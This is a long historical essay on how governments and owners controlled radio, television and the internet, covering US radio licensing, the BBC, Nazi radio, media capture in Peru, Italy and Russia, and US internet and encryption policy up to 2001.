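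Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, doubt that self-interest was the main motive. They show that members of Congress repeatedly warned that one company might buy up the stations and control political debate. Luther Johnson, a Texas congressman, argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, someone could still start another, but nobody could start another station once the frequencies had run out. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences and limited them to a fifth of a station's shares. Moss and Fein point out that this rule reduced the number of possible buyers for a station, so it can hardly have been intended to benefit station owners.

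These fears were probably sincere, but they do not explain why the licences remained free. Senator James Couzens of Michigan had objected to giving a government permit a resale value. A fee would have recovered some of that value for the public. The commission proposed one in 1929 and the House passed one in 1932, but no fee became law. Owners went on selling their stations for more than the equipment was worth.

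### The stations that lost their hours

The commission soon had to decide which stations served the public interest. It appointed three of its members, all with close ties to commercial broadcasting, to draw up a new plan, which they did in unpublicised meetings with commercial broadcasters and radio engineers. The result, General Order 40 of August 1928, gave nearly every station a new frequency:

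- Forty of the 90 channels went to powerful stations that had the frequency to themselves across the whole country.
- The other 600 or so stations shared the remaining 50 channels at much lower power, and stations in the same region often had to take turns during the day.
- Anyone could challenge a station for its frequency when its three-month licence ended. The commission usually divided the hours between the rivals and gave most of them to the one it preferred.

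Non-profit stations, many of them run by colleges, did badly under these rules. Few listeners or donors would support a station with a weak signal and a few daytime hours, so it could not afford the equipment that might have won it more power and airtime. The commission hardly ever had to refuse a renewal. It called stations that did not rely on advertising "propaganda" stations, meaning that they had a viewpoint to spread, and advised them to seek time on commercial stations. McChesney reports that their number fell from about 200 in 1927 to less than a third of that number in 1933. By 1934 they had 2 per cent of broadcast time. NBC and its rival CBS accounted for nearly 70 per cent of American broadcasting by 1931, after adjusting for power and hours, and they or their affiliates held all but three of the forty protected channels.

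The losers campaigned for change, among them a committee of nine educational associations, a Chicago labour station, a Catholic order with a station in New York, and the American Civil Liberties Union. Many listeners also disliked the advertising. Harold Lafount, a member of the radio commission who favoured commercial radio, warned station owners that the public might demand a government monopoly like England's. In May 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations, but the Senate rejected the proposal by 42 votes to 23. The Communications Act, passed the following month, replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulated the telephone and telegraph.

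Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, points out that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 law in 1934. By then it had seen seven years of results, and if members had mainly feared that a few companies would dominate the air, they would have had reason to change the law. This is fair evidence that most of them found the outcome tolerable, though it does not show whether they had wanted it from the start or had given way to a powerful industry.

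McChesney and Hazlett largely agree on who won but disagree about what would have been better. The reformers McChesney describes wanted a protected non-profit sector because they believed stations dependent on advertisers would discourage political debate. Hazlett prefers auctions, and argues that listeners have the least control over stations that can survive without pleasing them.

The result resembles regulatory capture, but officials also had power over the stations. A Commerce Department lawyer told the Senate in 1926 that a station without a transferable licence would have only "refuse value", and a broadcaster who annoyed the commission could lose the licence at the next renewal. In the early 1930s the commission took a Los Angeles preacher off the air for attacking public officials and other clergymen. In 1941 the FCC adopted rules to limit the networks' power over their affiliates.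 NBC challenged the rules, lost in the 1943 case in which the Supreme Court compared radio with traffic, and had to sell one of its two networks.

### British manufacturers found the BBC and give it up

British officials had seen American stations multiply and wanted to avoid the same confusion. The Post Office, which already licensed all radio transmitters, received dozens of applications in 1922 from manufacturers, who wanted programmes on the air because nobody would buy a receiver without them. It told the firms to cooperate. Marconi and five other large manufacturers founded the British Broadcasting Company that October, and any British manufacturer could buy a share.

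The Post Office gave the company a monopoly in practice. The company received half of the ten shillings that each household with a receiver paid every year, as well as a royalty on each set. For the first few years the sets had to be British-made. In return the manufacturers paid for the stations, carried no advertising, and accepted a limit of 7.5 per cent on their dividends. Newspaper owners, who feared the competition, obtained a rule that kept news off the air until the evening.

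Part of this bargain failed almost at once. Many listeners built their own sets, often from imported parts, and paid neither the royalty nor the licence fee. After an official inquiry in 1923, the government gave up the royalty and phased out the protection against foreign sets. The manufacturers then had little reason to keep the company, because they made their profits from selling receivers, which people would keep buying whoever produced the programmes. In March 1926 a second inquiry recommended a public corporation.

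John Reith, the company's general manager, had lobbied for this. He believed that a broadcaster should educate its audience and neither shareholders nor ministers should run it. The owners got their money back, and on 1 January 1927 the company became the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC), with a royal charter and governors chosen by the government. The licence fee made it independent of advertisers, and mostly of annual votes in Parliament. But ministers set the fee and could forbid the BBC to broadcast any particular matter. For its first year they banned it from broadcasting any political controversy.

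The General Strike of May 1926 came between the inquiry's report and the new charter, when the company's future still depended on ministers. Millions of people stopped work for nine days to support the coal miners. Most newspapers could not print, so radio became the main source of news. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, wanted the government to take over the company, but the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, left Reith in charge.

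Reith's news bulletins included statements from the trade unions, and listeners on both sides seem to have trusted them more than the government's own newspaper. But Baldwin spoke on the radio, while the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, was not allowed to. Reith also kept the Archbishop of Canterbury's appeal for a compromise off the air for several days after learning that the government disliked it. He wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial".

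The company kept its formal independence partly because Reith gave ministers most of what they would have gained by taking control. They also benefited from not giving orders, because the public was more likely to believe an independent broadcaster. Still, their restraint helped the company too, because having reported the unions' statements during the strike, it could more easily claim later that it had a duty to report such things.

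### German radio changes hands

The German Post Office and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924. The Post Office charged each subscriber 2 marks a month. The national government soon took a majority stake in the agency that supplied political news, and in 1926 it banned all political content.

The German government reversed this policy in 1929, when the Nazis and other nationalists forced a referendum against Germany's war reparations and ministers went on the radio to oppose them. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues counted politicians' radio appearances between 1923 and the March 1933 election. In the November 1932 election campaign, government speakers went on the air 17 times and the Nazis never did. The Nazis had spoken on the radio only four times since 1923.

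In 1932 German Chancellor Franz von Papen's government removed private investors from radio and put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry, which ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he therefore took over a system that already answered to the government. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, the Nazis went on the air 28 times, and Hitler spoke 16 times. His nationalist coalition partner appeared 12 times, and the other parties did not appear at all.

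Adena and colleagues used this reversal to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. They could not simply compare places with many and few listeners, since radio owners tended to be richer and more urban. They started from the location, frequency and power of each transmitter, and used an engineering model of how radio waves cross terrain to predict the signal in more than 900 districts. Subscription records let them convert this signal into the share of households likely to subscribe. Their main equation was, in simplified form,

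Nazi vote = β × slant × exposure + district effect + election effect + other controls,

where slant is 0 in 1928, −1 from 1929 to 1932 and +1 in 1933. The district effect removes anything about a place that stayed the same, such as its religion, and the election effect removes anything that moved the whole country. If β is positive, radio shifted votes in whichever direction the broadcasts leaned. They found that it was. They then estimated each change in content separately.

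| Election | Change in content since the previous election | Effect of 8.2 points more subscribers on the change in the Nazi vote | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Non-political to pro-government | −1.8 points | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Pro-government to pro-Nazi | +1.0 point | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The spread of radio to new areas cannot explain why its effect on the Nazi vote changed direction. When Adena and colleagues held each district's signal strength at its level in any one year, the effect was still negative in 1930 and positive in 1933. Signal strength had no significant effect in 1928, when radio was still non-political, as one would expect if the broadcasts caused the later differences.

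The 1930 radio campaign seems to have been more persuasive than the 1933 one. If each subscription reached four voters, then among listeners who could be influenced, the 1930 campaign persuaded about 37 per cent to avoid extremist parties, while the 1933 campaign persuaded about 10 per cent to vote Nazi. In 1933 the Nazis were mainly courting poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of supporting a party than into it, because they can choose not to vote.

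The direction of radio's effect is more certain than the estimates of the vote without it, which assume that the parties would not have campaigned harder by other means. In 1933 the Nazis were also arresting Communists and attacking Social Democratic meetings, and if this violence was worse in places with a good signal, its effect may have been attributed to radio. Even if the estimates are correct, Hitler might have gained the power to rule by decree without radio. The Nazis and their partner, which won 8 per cent, might have lost their narrow majority, but the law granting him that power needed two-thirds of the votes in parliament, and he obtained them by excluding the Communists and winning over the Catholic Centre Party.

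The cheap receiver came too late to affect that election. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, presented the *Volksempfänger*, or "people's receiver", in August 1933. Its model number, VE 301, commemorated the date of Hitler's appointment. It cost 76 marks, much less than most sets. The government fixed the design and the price, and 28 manufacturers built it to a shared quota. They earned little on each one but could count on large sales during a depression. The share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65 per cent in 1938, helped by rising incomes and exemptions from the subscription fee.

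Unlike the British firms of 1922, the manufacturers had never had any say over the programmes. They also could not count on the regime to protect them. Siegmund Loewe, a Jewish radio pioneer whose company made the people's receiver, had to emigrate and lost the business.

Adena and colleagues also studied radio's effects once the dictatorship was secure. In cities with a stronger signal in 1937, residents sent more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and more Jews were deported before 1942. Most of these deportations began with denunciations by neighbours. The effect was strongest in cities where Jews had been attacked during the Black Death of 1348–50. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but had not attacked it, a stronger signal was associated with fewer letters and fewer deportations. Radio should not have reduced denunciations anywhere if it had only shown people what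 they could do without punishment, so some listeners must have turned against the propaganda.

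## Television owners and governments in Italy, Peru and Russia since 1980

In 1933 the Nazis could fill German radio with their own speakers because the state already controlled the stations. Many later governments faced private television owners and constitutions that promised a free press, but they could still pay the owners, do them favours or threaten them. Media capture occurs when a government gets media owners to suppress unfavourable news in return for money or favours.

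### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, worked out when a government will find it worthwhile to capture the media. Their model has n identical outlets, an incumbent politician who may be bad, and voters who cannot tell before the election. If she is bad, the outlets may find proof. The game then has three steps:

1. The incumbent learns what the outlets have found and privately offers each of them money to drop the story.
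2. Each outlet either takes the money and stays silent, or refuses it and publishes.
3. If any outlet publishes, voters learn the truth and replace her.

The outcome depends on three other quantities. The story's audience is worth a in total, split equally among the outlets that publish it. Staying in office is worth r to the incumbent. Each unit of benefit that reaches an outlet costs her τ, which is higher where laws or prosecutors make such payments difficult.

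One might expect her to pay each outlet only the revenue it gives up. If six outlets all published, each would earn a/6. But an outlet that expects the other five to stay silent could publish alone and earn the whole of a. It will not accept less than that, so its silence costs her τa. She can afford to silence all the outlets if

n ≤ r/(τa).

Suppose that a is 10, τ is 1.5 and r is 50. The limit is then 3.3 outlets.

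| Outlets | Each earns if all publish | Cost of silencing each | Total cost | Value of staying in office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 | She silences both |
| 6 | 1.7 | 15 | 90 | 50 | All six publish |

If each outlet accepted only its lost share, the total would be 15 in both rows, and more outlets would not protect voters.

Ownership matters because it affects τ. A government can easily reward a newspaper whose owner has other businesses. Besley and Prat give the example of the FIAT group, which controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers until 2003 and could gain from limits on Asian car imports. They expect outlets with many shareholders and no other interests to be the hardest to influence.

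They also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, the president or prime minister had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. The gap was almost as large between countries with concentrated newspaper ownership and those with dispersed ownership. As they acknowledge, this does not show what caused what, because a ruler who stays in office longer also has more time to take over newspapers.

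In Peru, contrary to the basic model's assumptions, no single outlet could inform every voter, and the incumbent could punish outlets as well as reward them.

### Montesinos's price list

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990, and his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed officials and media owners on his behalf. Montesinos kept receipts, made people sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings so that he could prove the recipients' guilt. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid to different people. The figures below cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

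| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–$10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–$20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Owners of the large television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million | More than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because the records are incomplete. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined.

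Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month. In return, the channel let him review each day's news before broadcast and agreed not to mention any candidate for president or congress without his written approval. He owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day if he paid late. No court would have enforced the contract, so he paid in monthly instalments to give the owners a reason to comply. He also helped channels with lawsuits and debts, and the state became Peru's biggest advertiser.

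McMillan and Zoido give two main reasons why bribing television channels cost so much more than bribing politicians and judges. The first is that politicians and judges were replaceable. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in congress after the 2000 election and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five others to inform on their parties. No single member could demand a fortune, because someone else would take the money. The second reason is that Montesinos needed every popular channel, since any one of them could expose him. Each outlet in Besley and Prat's model is so expensive for the same reason.

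The other reason is that television let citizens act together. Someone who learns of a government crime may not protest if he thinks nobody else knows, but if he saw it on television, he knows that millions of others did too. Montesinos worried much less about newspapers, and dismissed the 80,000-copy print run of the leading daily, *El Comercio*.

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. The bribes alone cannot establish this, because their size also depended on how many people were willing to take them. By 1997 Fujimori had made 73 per cent of judges provisional, so the government could dismiss them. Judges therefore accepted smaller bribes, but an independent court might still have been a serious obstacle. The television owners were also richer than the judges, although their channels were heavily in debt. Montesinos's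 own remarks are better evidence that he feared television most.

Montesinos used coercion as well as money. In 1997 Channel 2, whose majority owner was the Israeli-born Baruch Ivcher, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. Ivcher later said that he had turned down $19 million six months earlier. The threat of losing a channel presumably made other owners more willing to sell, but the government's action against Ivcher led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the U.S. House of Representatives.

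### The channel he did not buy

Montesinos left one channel alone, a cable service called Channel N that had only tens of thousands of subscribers and belonged to the family that owned *El Comercio*. He may have thought it too small to matter, or its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell.

On 14 September 2000 two opposition congressmen released a video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's party. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N broadcast the video repeatedly, and activists showed it on large screens in the streets. The other channels soon broadcast it too, since they had little to gain from hiding a story that everyone was discussing. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

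Channel N mattered because it made the other channels' silence useless, but its few subscribers could not have brought down the government by themselves. The government was already weak. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, and many Peruvians believed Fujimori had rigged his re-election in May. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma seemed to order officials to harass his opponents, but Kuchma survived the protests.

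### How Berlusconi kept his channels

In Italy the state had a monopoly on television until 1976, when private stations gained the right to broadcast, but only locally. Silvio Berlusconi, a property developer, got around this limit in 1980 by having separate local stations show the same programmes at the same time, forming a network called Canale 5. The Constitutional Court ruled against such arrangements in 1981, but by 1984 Berlusconi had bought his two main competitors, Italia 1 and Rete 4.

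In October 1984 judges in Turin, Rome and Pescara ordered Silvio Berlusconi's transmitters seized. The prime minister, Bettino Craxi, issued an emergency decree within days to put the channels back on the air. Parliament rejected it in November, so Craxi issued another in December, which Parliament turned into law in February 1985. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, describe Craxi as Berlusconi's long-term political sponsor. After the law passed, the network grew quickly. About half of Italians could receive a good signal in 1985, and 98 per cent could by the end of 1990.

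Berlusconi's channels had no newscasts until 1991, so Craxi cannot have helped him in return for friendly news coverage. The channels showed films, quiz shows and American serials, and restoring them was popular because many viewers were angry when they went off the air. Money may also have been involved. In 1998 a Milan court convicted Berlusconi of illegally paying Craxi billions of lire in 1991, but the case lapsed on appeal because too much time had passed.

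The broadcasting law of August 1990 let one owner hold up to three national channels, the number Berlusconi already had. Five ministers resigned in protest. Durante and colleagues note that the law also made it hard for new broadcasters to obtain licences, so Berlusconi and the state broadcaster, RAI, continued to share most of the audience. The law therefore kept the number of media outlets, which is n in Besley and Prat's model, small.

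The alliance ended when corruption investigations destroyed the governing parties in 1992 and 1993. Berlusconi lost his protectors, and the next election seemed likely to go to the left, which wanted to reform the media industry. He founded his own party, Forza Italia, three months before the March 1994 election. It won more votes than any other party, and he became prime minister that May. His first government lasted only until January 1995, but he governed again from 2001 to 2006 and from 2008 to 2011.

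### Did his channels win him votes?

Durante and colleagues asked whether people who had received Silvio Berlusconi's channels early were more likely to vote for him a decade later. As in the study of German radio under the Nazis, they used an engineering model to predict the signal, in this case from each of the 1,710 transmitters his network used in 1985. They compared municipalities in the same electoral district and local labour market, and allowed for the signal each would have received without mountains in the way. The remaining differences in signal came mostly from the terrain.

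An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength, a typical difference between municipalities, raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by about 0.9 percentage points. The effect lasted for five elections, from 1994 to 2008. In 2013, municipalities with a stronger signal gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with different policies, which suggests that the channels had not simply made viewers loyal to Berlusconi.

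Signal strength was unrelated to how these places had voted between 1976 and 1992, as expected if television caused the difference. But it was related to income and education, so Durante and colleagues controlled for both.

The effect was close to 10 points among people who first received the channels before age ten or after 55. The two groups seem to have responded for different reasons. Those who were children at the time did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and took less interest in politics, which may have made them more receptive to Berlusconi, who used simpler language than his rivals. The older viewers grew attached to the channels and later watched their newscasts, which favoured him.

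These estimates do not show whether Berlusconi would have won without television. Almost every municipality could receive his channels by 1990, so the study measures only the effect of receiving their entertainment programmes a few years earlier. It excludes any help the channels gave him during the 1994 campaign, when nearly all Italians could watch them.

### Advertisers find a way to please the prime minister

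Berlusconi kept his television company while he governed because Italian law did not require him to sell it. This gave other businesses a way to enrich him. DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues (2016), in *Market-Based Lobbying*, tested whether companies hoping for favourable regulation moved their advertising to his channels when he was in power.

They expected regulated industries to respond most, since these had the most to gain from a friendly government. Suppose 40 per cent of advertisers are regulated, and each expects an advertisement on his channels to earn it goodwill worth 10. Because the number of slots is fixed, the price rises, in their model by about 40 per cent of 10, or 4. Regulated companies are still 6 better off for each slot they buy, so they buy more. The others would pay 4 more without gaining any goodwill, so some of them move to RAI.

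DellaVigna and colleagues compared 22 industries from 1993 to 2009, and asked Italian economists to rate how much scope each had for regulatory favours. As the model predicted, Berlusconi's channels took a larger share of advertising spending when he was in power, mainly because their prices rose and RAI's fell. Regulated industries also shifted their advertising towards his channels more than other industries did, and changes in the audience did not explain this. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that his company made over €1 billion in additional profit, and that the regulated companies expected favours worth about €2 billion.

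The study shows what companies paid but not what they received. Some may have got nothing. Others may have feared punishment if they did not advertise, which would make the payments closer to extortion than lobbying. DellaVigna and colleagues cannot rule this out. In either case, a prime minister who owned television channels could collect money through them, whereas in Peru Montesinos had to pay the owners.

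Berlusconi lost the elections of 1996 and 2006 despite his control of television. These defeats are hard to reconcile with the basic version of Besley and Prat's model, in which a government that captures the media never loses. Italians could still read critical newspapers and judge the economy for themselves.

### Russia's bankers and the election of 1996

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election the following June. Under a scheme called loans for shares, the government borrowed from a few well-connected banks and gave them shares in major state companies as security. If it did not repay, the banks could sell the shares, and they mostly sold them to themselves. The banks often ran the auctions they bid in. Vladimir Potanin's bank won 38 per cent of Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers, with a loan of $170.1 million,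 only $100,000 above the minimum. The organisers had disqualified another bid twice as large.

The lenders could not sell the shares until September 1996, after the election. A Communist president would probably have cancelled the arrangement, so the lenders needed Yeltsin to win before they could become owners. This timing made the bargain largely self-enforcing, as Montesinos's monthly payments had done in Peru.

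At the start of 1996 Yeltsin's support was in single figures, and the Communist Gennady Zyuganov was ahead. A group of rich businessmen, by then known as the oligarchs, agreed to finance Yeltsin's campaign. Two of them controlled much of the news. Boris Berezovsky had great influence over ORT, the channel with the largest audience, although the state owned 51 per cent of it. Vladimir Gusinsky had founded NTV, the main private channel, whose critical reporting on the war in Chechnya had angered the government. He had taken no part in loans for shares, but he too had reason to fear the Communists. NTV's president, Igor Malashenko, joined Yeltsin's campaign team without leaving the channel.

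Television channels gave Yeltsin generous coverage and attacked Zyuganov. Yeltsin had a heart attack shortly before the second round in July, and his campaign hid it from voters. He won by about 54 per cent to 40. That autumn NTV, which had previously had its frequency for only part of the day, received it for the whole day. By then Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, had bought 30 per cent of the channel. It is hard to say whether television decided the election, since many voters feared a return to Communist rule and Yeltsin also spent heavily on overdue wages and pensions.

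The public lost the most from these arrangements. It had owned the companies whose shares the government gave up cheaply, and in 1996 it could find little balanced news about the candidates.

### How NTV changed hands

By the parliamentary election of December 1999, the oligarchs were no longer united. Berezovsky's ORT supported Unity, a new party that backed the prime minister, Vladimir Putin. NTV, which about three-quarters of Russians could receive, gave favourable coverage to Unity's rivals. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared votes in places with stronger and weaker NTV signals. They estimated that the channel cut Unity's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised that of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points.

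The effect is large, given that Unity received only about 23 per cent of the vote. Durante and colleagues describe NTV as independent, and it was the only national channel outside the government's control. But NTV had its own political interests, so the study measures the effect of adding a channel with a different bias, not the effect of neutral news. The estimate still shows how much the government could gain by silencing the channel.

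In May 2000, days after Putin's inauguration as president, armed police raided the offices of Gusinsky's company. In June prosecutors had Gusinsky arrested on fraud charges, and in July he agreed to sell his media businesses to Gazprom. The press minister signed an annex to the contract that promised to end the prosecution. Gusinsky then left the country and said he had signed under pressure. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the state had used his detention to make him sell.

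The government also had a more conventional means of pressure in NTV's debts. The channel had borrowed heavily, advertising had collapsed in the financial crisis of 1998, and Gazprom had guaranteed some of the loans. In April 2001 Gazprom used its shares to replace the channel's management. The new managers took over the building early on a Saturday morning, and many journalists walked out. A few years later, Besley and Prat wrote that state-controlled companies owned all of Russia's national broadcasters, even though the constitution still banned censorship.

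### Why Berlusconi rose and the oligarchs fell

Berlusconi and the Russian oligarchs owed much of their wealth to political favours, and both lost their protectors within a few years. Berlusconi's protectors lost power in the corruption scandals, and Yeltsin, who had protected the oligarchs, resigned on the last day of 1999. An outgoing ruler cannot make his successor honour his promises, so the owners had to find new protectors.

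Berlusconi could seek office himself because the centre-right parties had collapsed, leaving millions of voters without a party. He presented himself as a self-made businessman and a political outsider. A Russian oligarch would have found it much harder to run for office. Many Russians blamed the oligarchs for taking the country's wealth, and by 2000 Putin was a popular president with the support of the police and prosecutors. Berezovsky had helped Putin to power and hoped to influence him, but they soon quarrelled, and Berezovsky moved abroad and gave up his share of ORT.

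Their finances differed too. Advertising made Berlusconi's channels profitable, while NTV depended on loans guaranteed by a state-controlled company. Debt cannot be the whole explanation, because Ivcher lost his channel in Peru without the government calling in any debt. In both his case and Gusinsky's, the government could use the legal system against an owner who refused to cooperate, and owners will accept almost any terms when the alternative is prison or exile.

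Italian governments had less power of this kind. The left was in office from 1996 to 2001 and had good reason to weaken Berlusconi, but he kept all three channels. Prosecutors pursued him, but they did not take orders from ministers, and he could defend himself in court. Many voters also supported him. In a referendum in June 1995, after a campaign that his channels joined, most of those who voted rejected a proposal to bar any owner from holding more than one national channel.

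## The internet and the American state, 1969–2019

On 30 April 1995, six weeks before Italians voted to let Silvio Berlusconi keep his three television channels, the American government switched off NSFNET, the publicly funded backbone that had joined the country's computer networks. Private companies took over its traffic. A website, unlike a television channel, needed no licence that officials could award or withdraw. But a handful of companies soon carried most people's messages, and American courts could give those companies orders.

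### From the Defense Department to private networks

Abbate's *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet* traces the internet to ARPANET, an experimental network that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) created in 1969, when few commercial networks existed. ARPANET split messages into small packets that travelled separately, so many users could share a line. ARPA's Lawrence Roberts later recalled offering the network to AT&T, which turned it down. Computer makers and telephone companies later sold rival systems, but none came to dominate the market. Meanwhile, ARPA's design, which anyone could use for free, spread.

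The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, started NSFNET in the mid-1980s to connect universities to its supercomputers. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran the network from 1987 with IBM and the telephone company MCI. NSF allowed only research and educational traffic. In March 1991 it admitted the research arms of companies if they were doing open scholarly work, according to Living Internet.

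These limits helped create a private industry, because anyone who wanted to send ordinary business traffic had to use other lines. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking programme, used his power to interpret and enforce the rules to promote privatisation. In 1991 three commercial networks began exchanging traffic without going through NSFNET.

In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI announced a non-profit company, ANS, which ran NSFNET as Merit's subcontractor. Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) recounts that the core equipment moved from the universities to MCI's premises. ANS then set up a subsidiary to sell commercial service over the same lines. Competitors complained that it was selling capacity the public had paid for, and Congress held hearings in 1992.

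According to *Privatizing the Internet* (2010), NSF also had to deal with scientists who wanted a purely academic network and politicians such as Al Gore who wanted a broader one for research and education. It eventually paid for four privately owned access points where any provider could exchange traffic with others (Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*). NSF mostly just stopped being the largest customer, unlike the Japanese government of the 1880s, which had sold its factories. It also attached few conditions. No law obliged a large internet network to exchange traffic with a small one, whereas AT&T had promised in 1913 to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

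### What the 1990s settlement gave firms

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 dealt mainly with older industries. It let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter each other's markets, and required the local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. It also removed the national limit on how many radio stations one owner could hold. The Act was meant to increase competition, but within ten years mergers had combined most of the local companies that once belonged to AT&T into two groups.

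Section 230, a short provision in the same act, mattered more to internet firms. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a customer's message accusing a brokerage of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it deleted offensive posts. A service that never looked at its customers' posts would have been safer. Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse this. A service would not count as the publisher of what somebody else posted, and it could remove material in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. There were exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property.

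Section 230 shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) argues that the law had a narrow purpose but ended up supporting a new kind of business, in which users supply the content and the company sells advertisers access to them. Without this protection, if a site received a million posts a day and ten led to lawsuits costing $50,000 each, it would pay 50 cents per post, probably far more than it could earn from advertising beside each post. Under Section 230, Facebook and YouTube could grow enormous without employing people to check everything users posted. The law can't fully explain their success, since they also came to dominate European markets, where they had weaker protection.

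People defamed online lost out. In 1995 anonymous messages on America Online falsely claimed that a Seattle man, Kenneth Zeran, was selling T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. He received death threats and asked the company to act. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even though he had told it about the messages.

In the same year the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, written under the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. It said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid new taxes and unnecessary rules. American diplomats urged other countries to do the same. Officials still intervened when they disliked a private plan. Farrell and Newman recount that Jon Postel, an engineer who had long managed internet addresses, wanted a global institution to take charge with help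 from a United Nations agency. The government threatened him with criminal sanctions and gave the job to ICANN, a Californian non-profit, under a contract that left the Commerce Department with an implicit veto.

Successive governments believed that an open internet dominated by American companies was good for exports and would help to spread democracy, and they held back from controls to keep it that way. Although nobody signed an agreement to trade these favours for anything, the government and the companies were in that sense already a coalition before the government asked the companies for data.

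### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Police and intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to listen in, and in April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It worked as follows:

1. Two telephones agreed on a temporary key and scrambled the call with it.
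2. Each chip also sent a block of data that contained the temporary key, itself scrambled with a permanent key unique to that chip.
3. Two government agencies each held half of the permanent key.
4. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves, recover the temporary key and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to stop the government from decrypting calls made with its Clipper chip. Each call included a block of data from which the government could recover the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a number only 16 bits long, which has 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the government would recover a useless key. Industry was not united against the chip, since AT&T had agreed to put it in its telephones. Few people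 outside the government bought those telephones.

The other method of control was the export licence. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could usually export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French student with access to about a hundred computers broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days.

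Software companies feared losing overseas customers to foreign competitors. Researchers wanted to publish their work, and civil liberties groups objected to a system that kept a spare key to everyone's conversations. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) treats researchers as a third party alongside states and firms, and in this dispute they did things that companies could not easily do. Phil Zimmermann gave away a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him until 1996. His supporters legally exported its code as a printed book, which volunteers scanned abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his code. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was a form of speech, but later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case.

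By January 2000, more than 250 members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax export controls on encryption. That month the government let companies export most retail encryption, whatever the key length, after a single review.

The controls failed largely because refusing a licence hurt American sellers more than foreign buyers, who could get the same mathematics elsewhere. Gore, by then vice-president, was also running for president and wanted support from the technology industry, which may have affected the timing. The state did better with telephone companies, which it already regulated. A 1994 law required them to design their networks so that police could tap them, and authorised $500 million to cover their costs. According to documents leaked in 2013, the NSA also covertly influenced the design of commercial products, as part of a programme costing about $250 million a year.

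### Companies as a source of intelligence after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised a secret programme, STELLARWIND, that collected communications and records without the usual court orders. Farrell and Newman note that the Justice Department's own lawyers eventually found it illegal, and that other programmes replaced it. Large telephone companies cooperated, though Qwest reportedly refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court order. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and customers filed about forty lawsuits.

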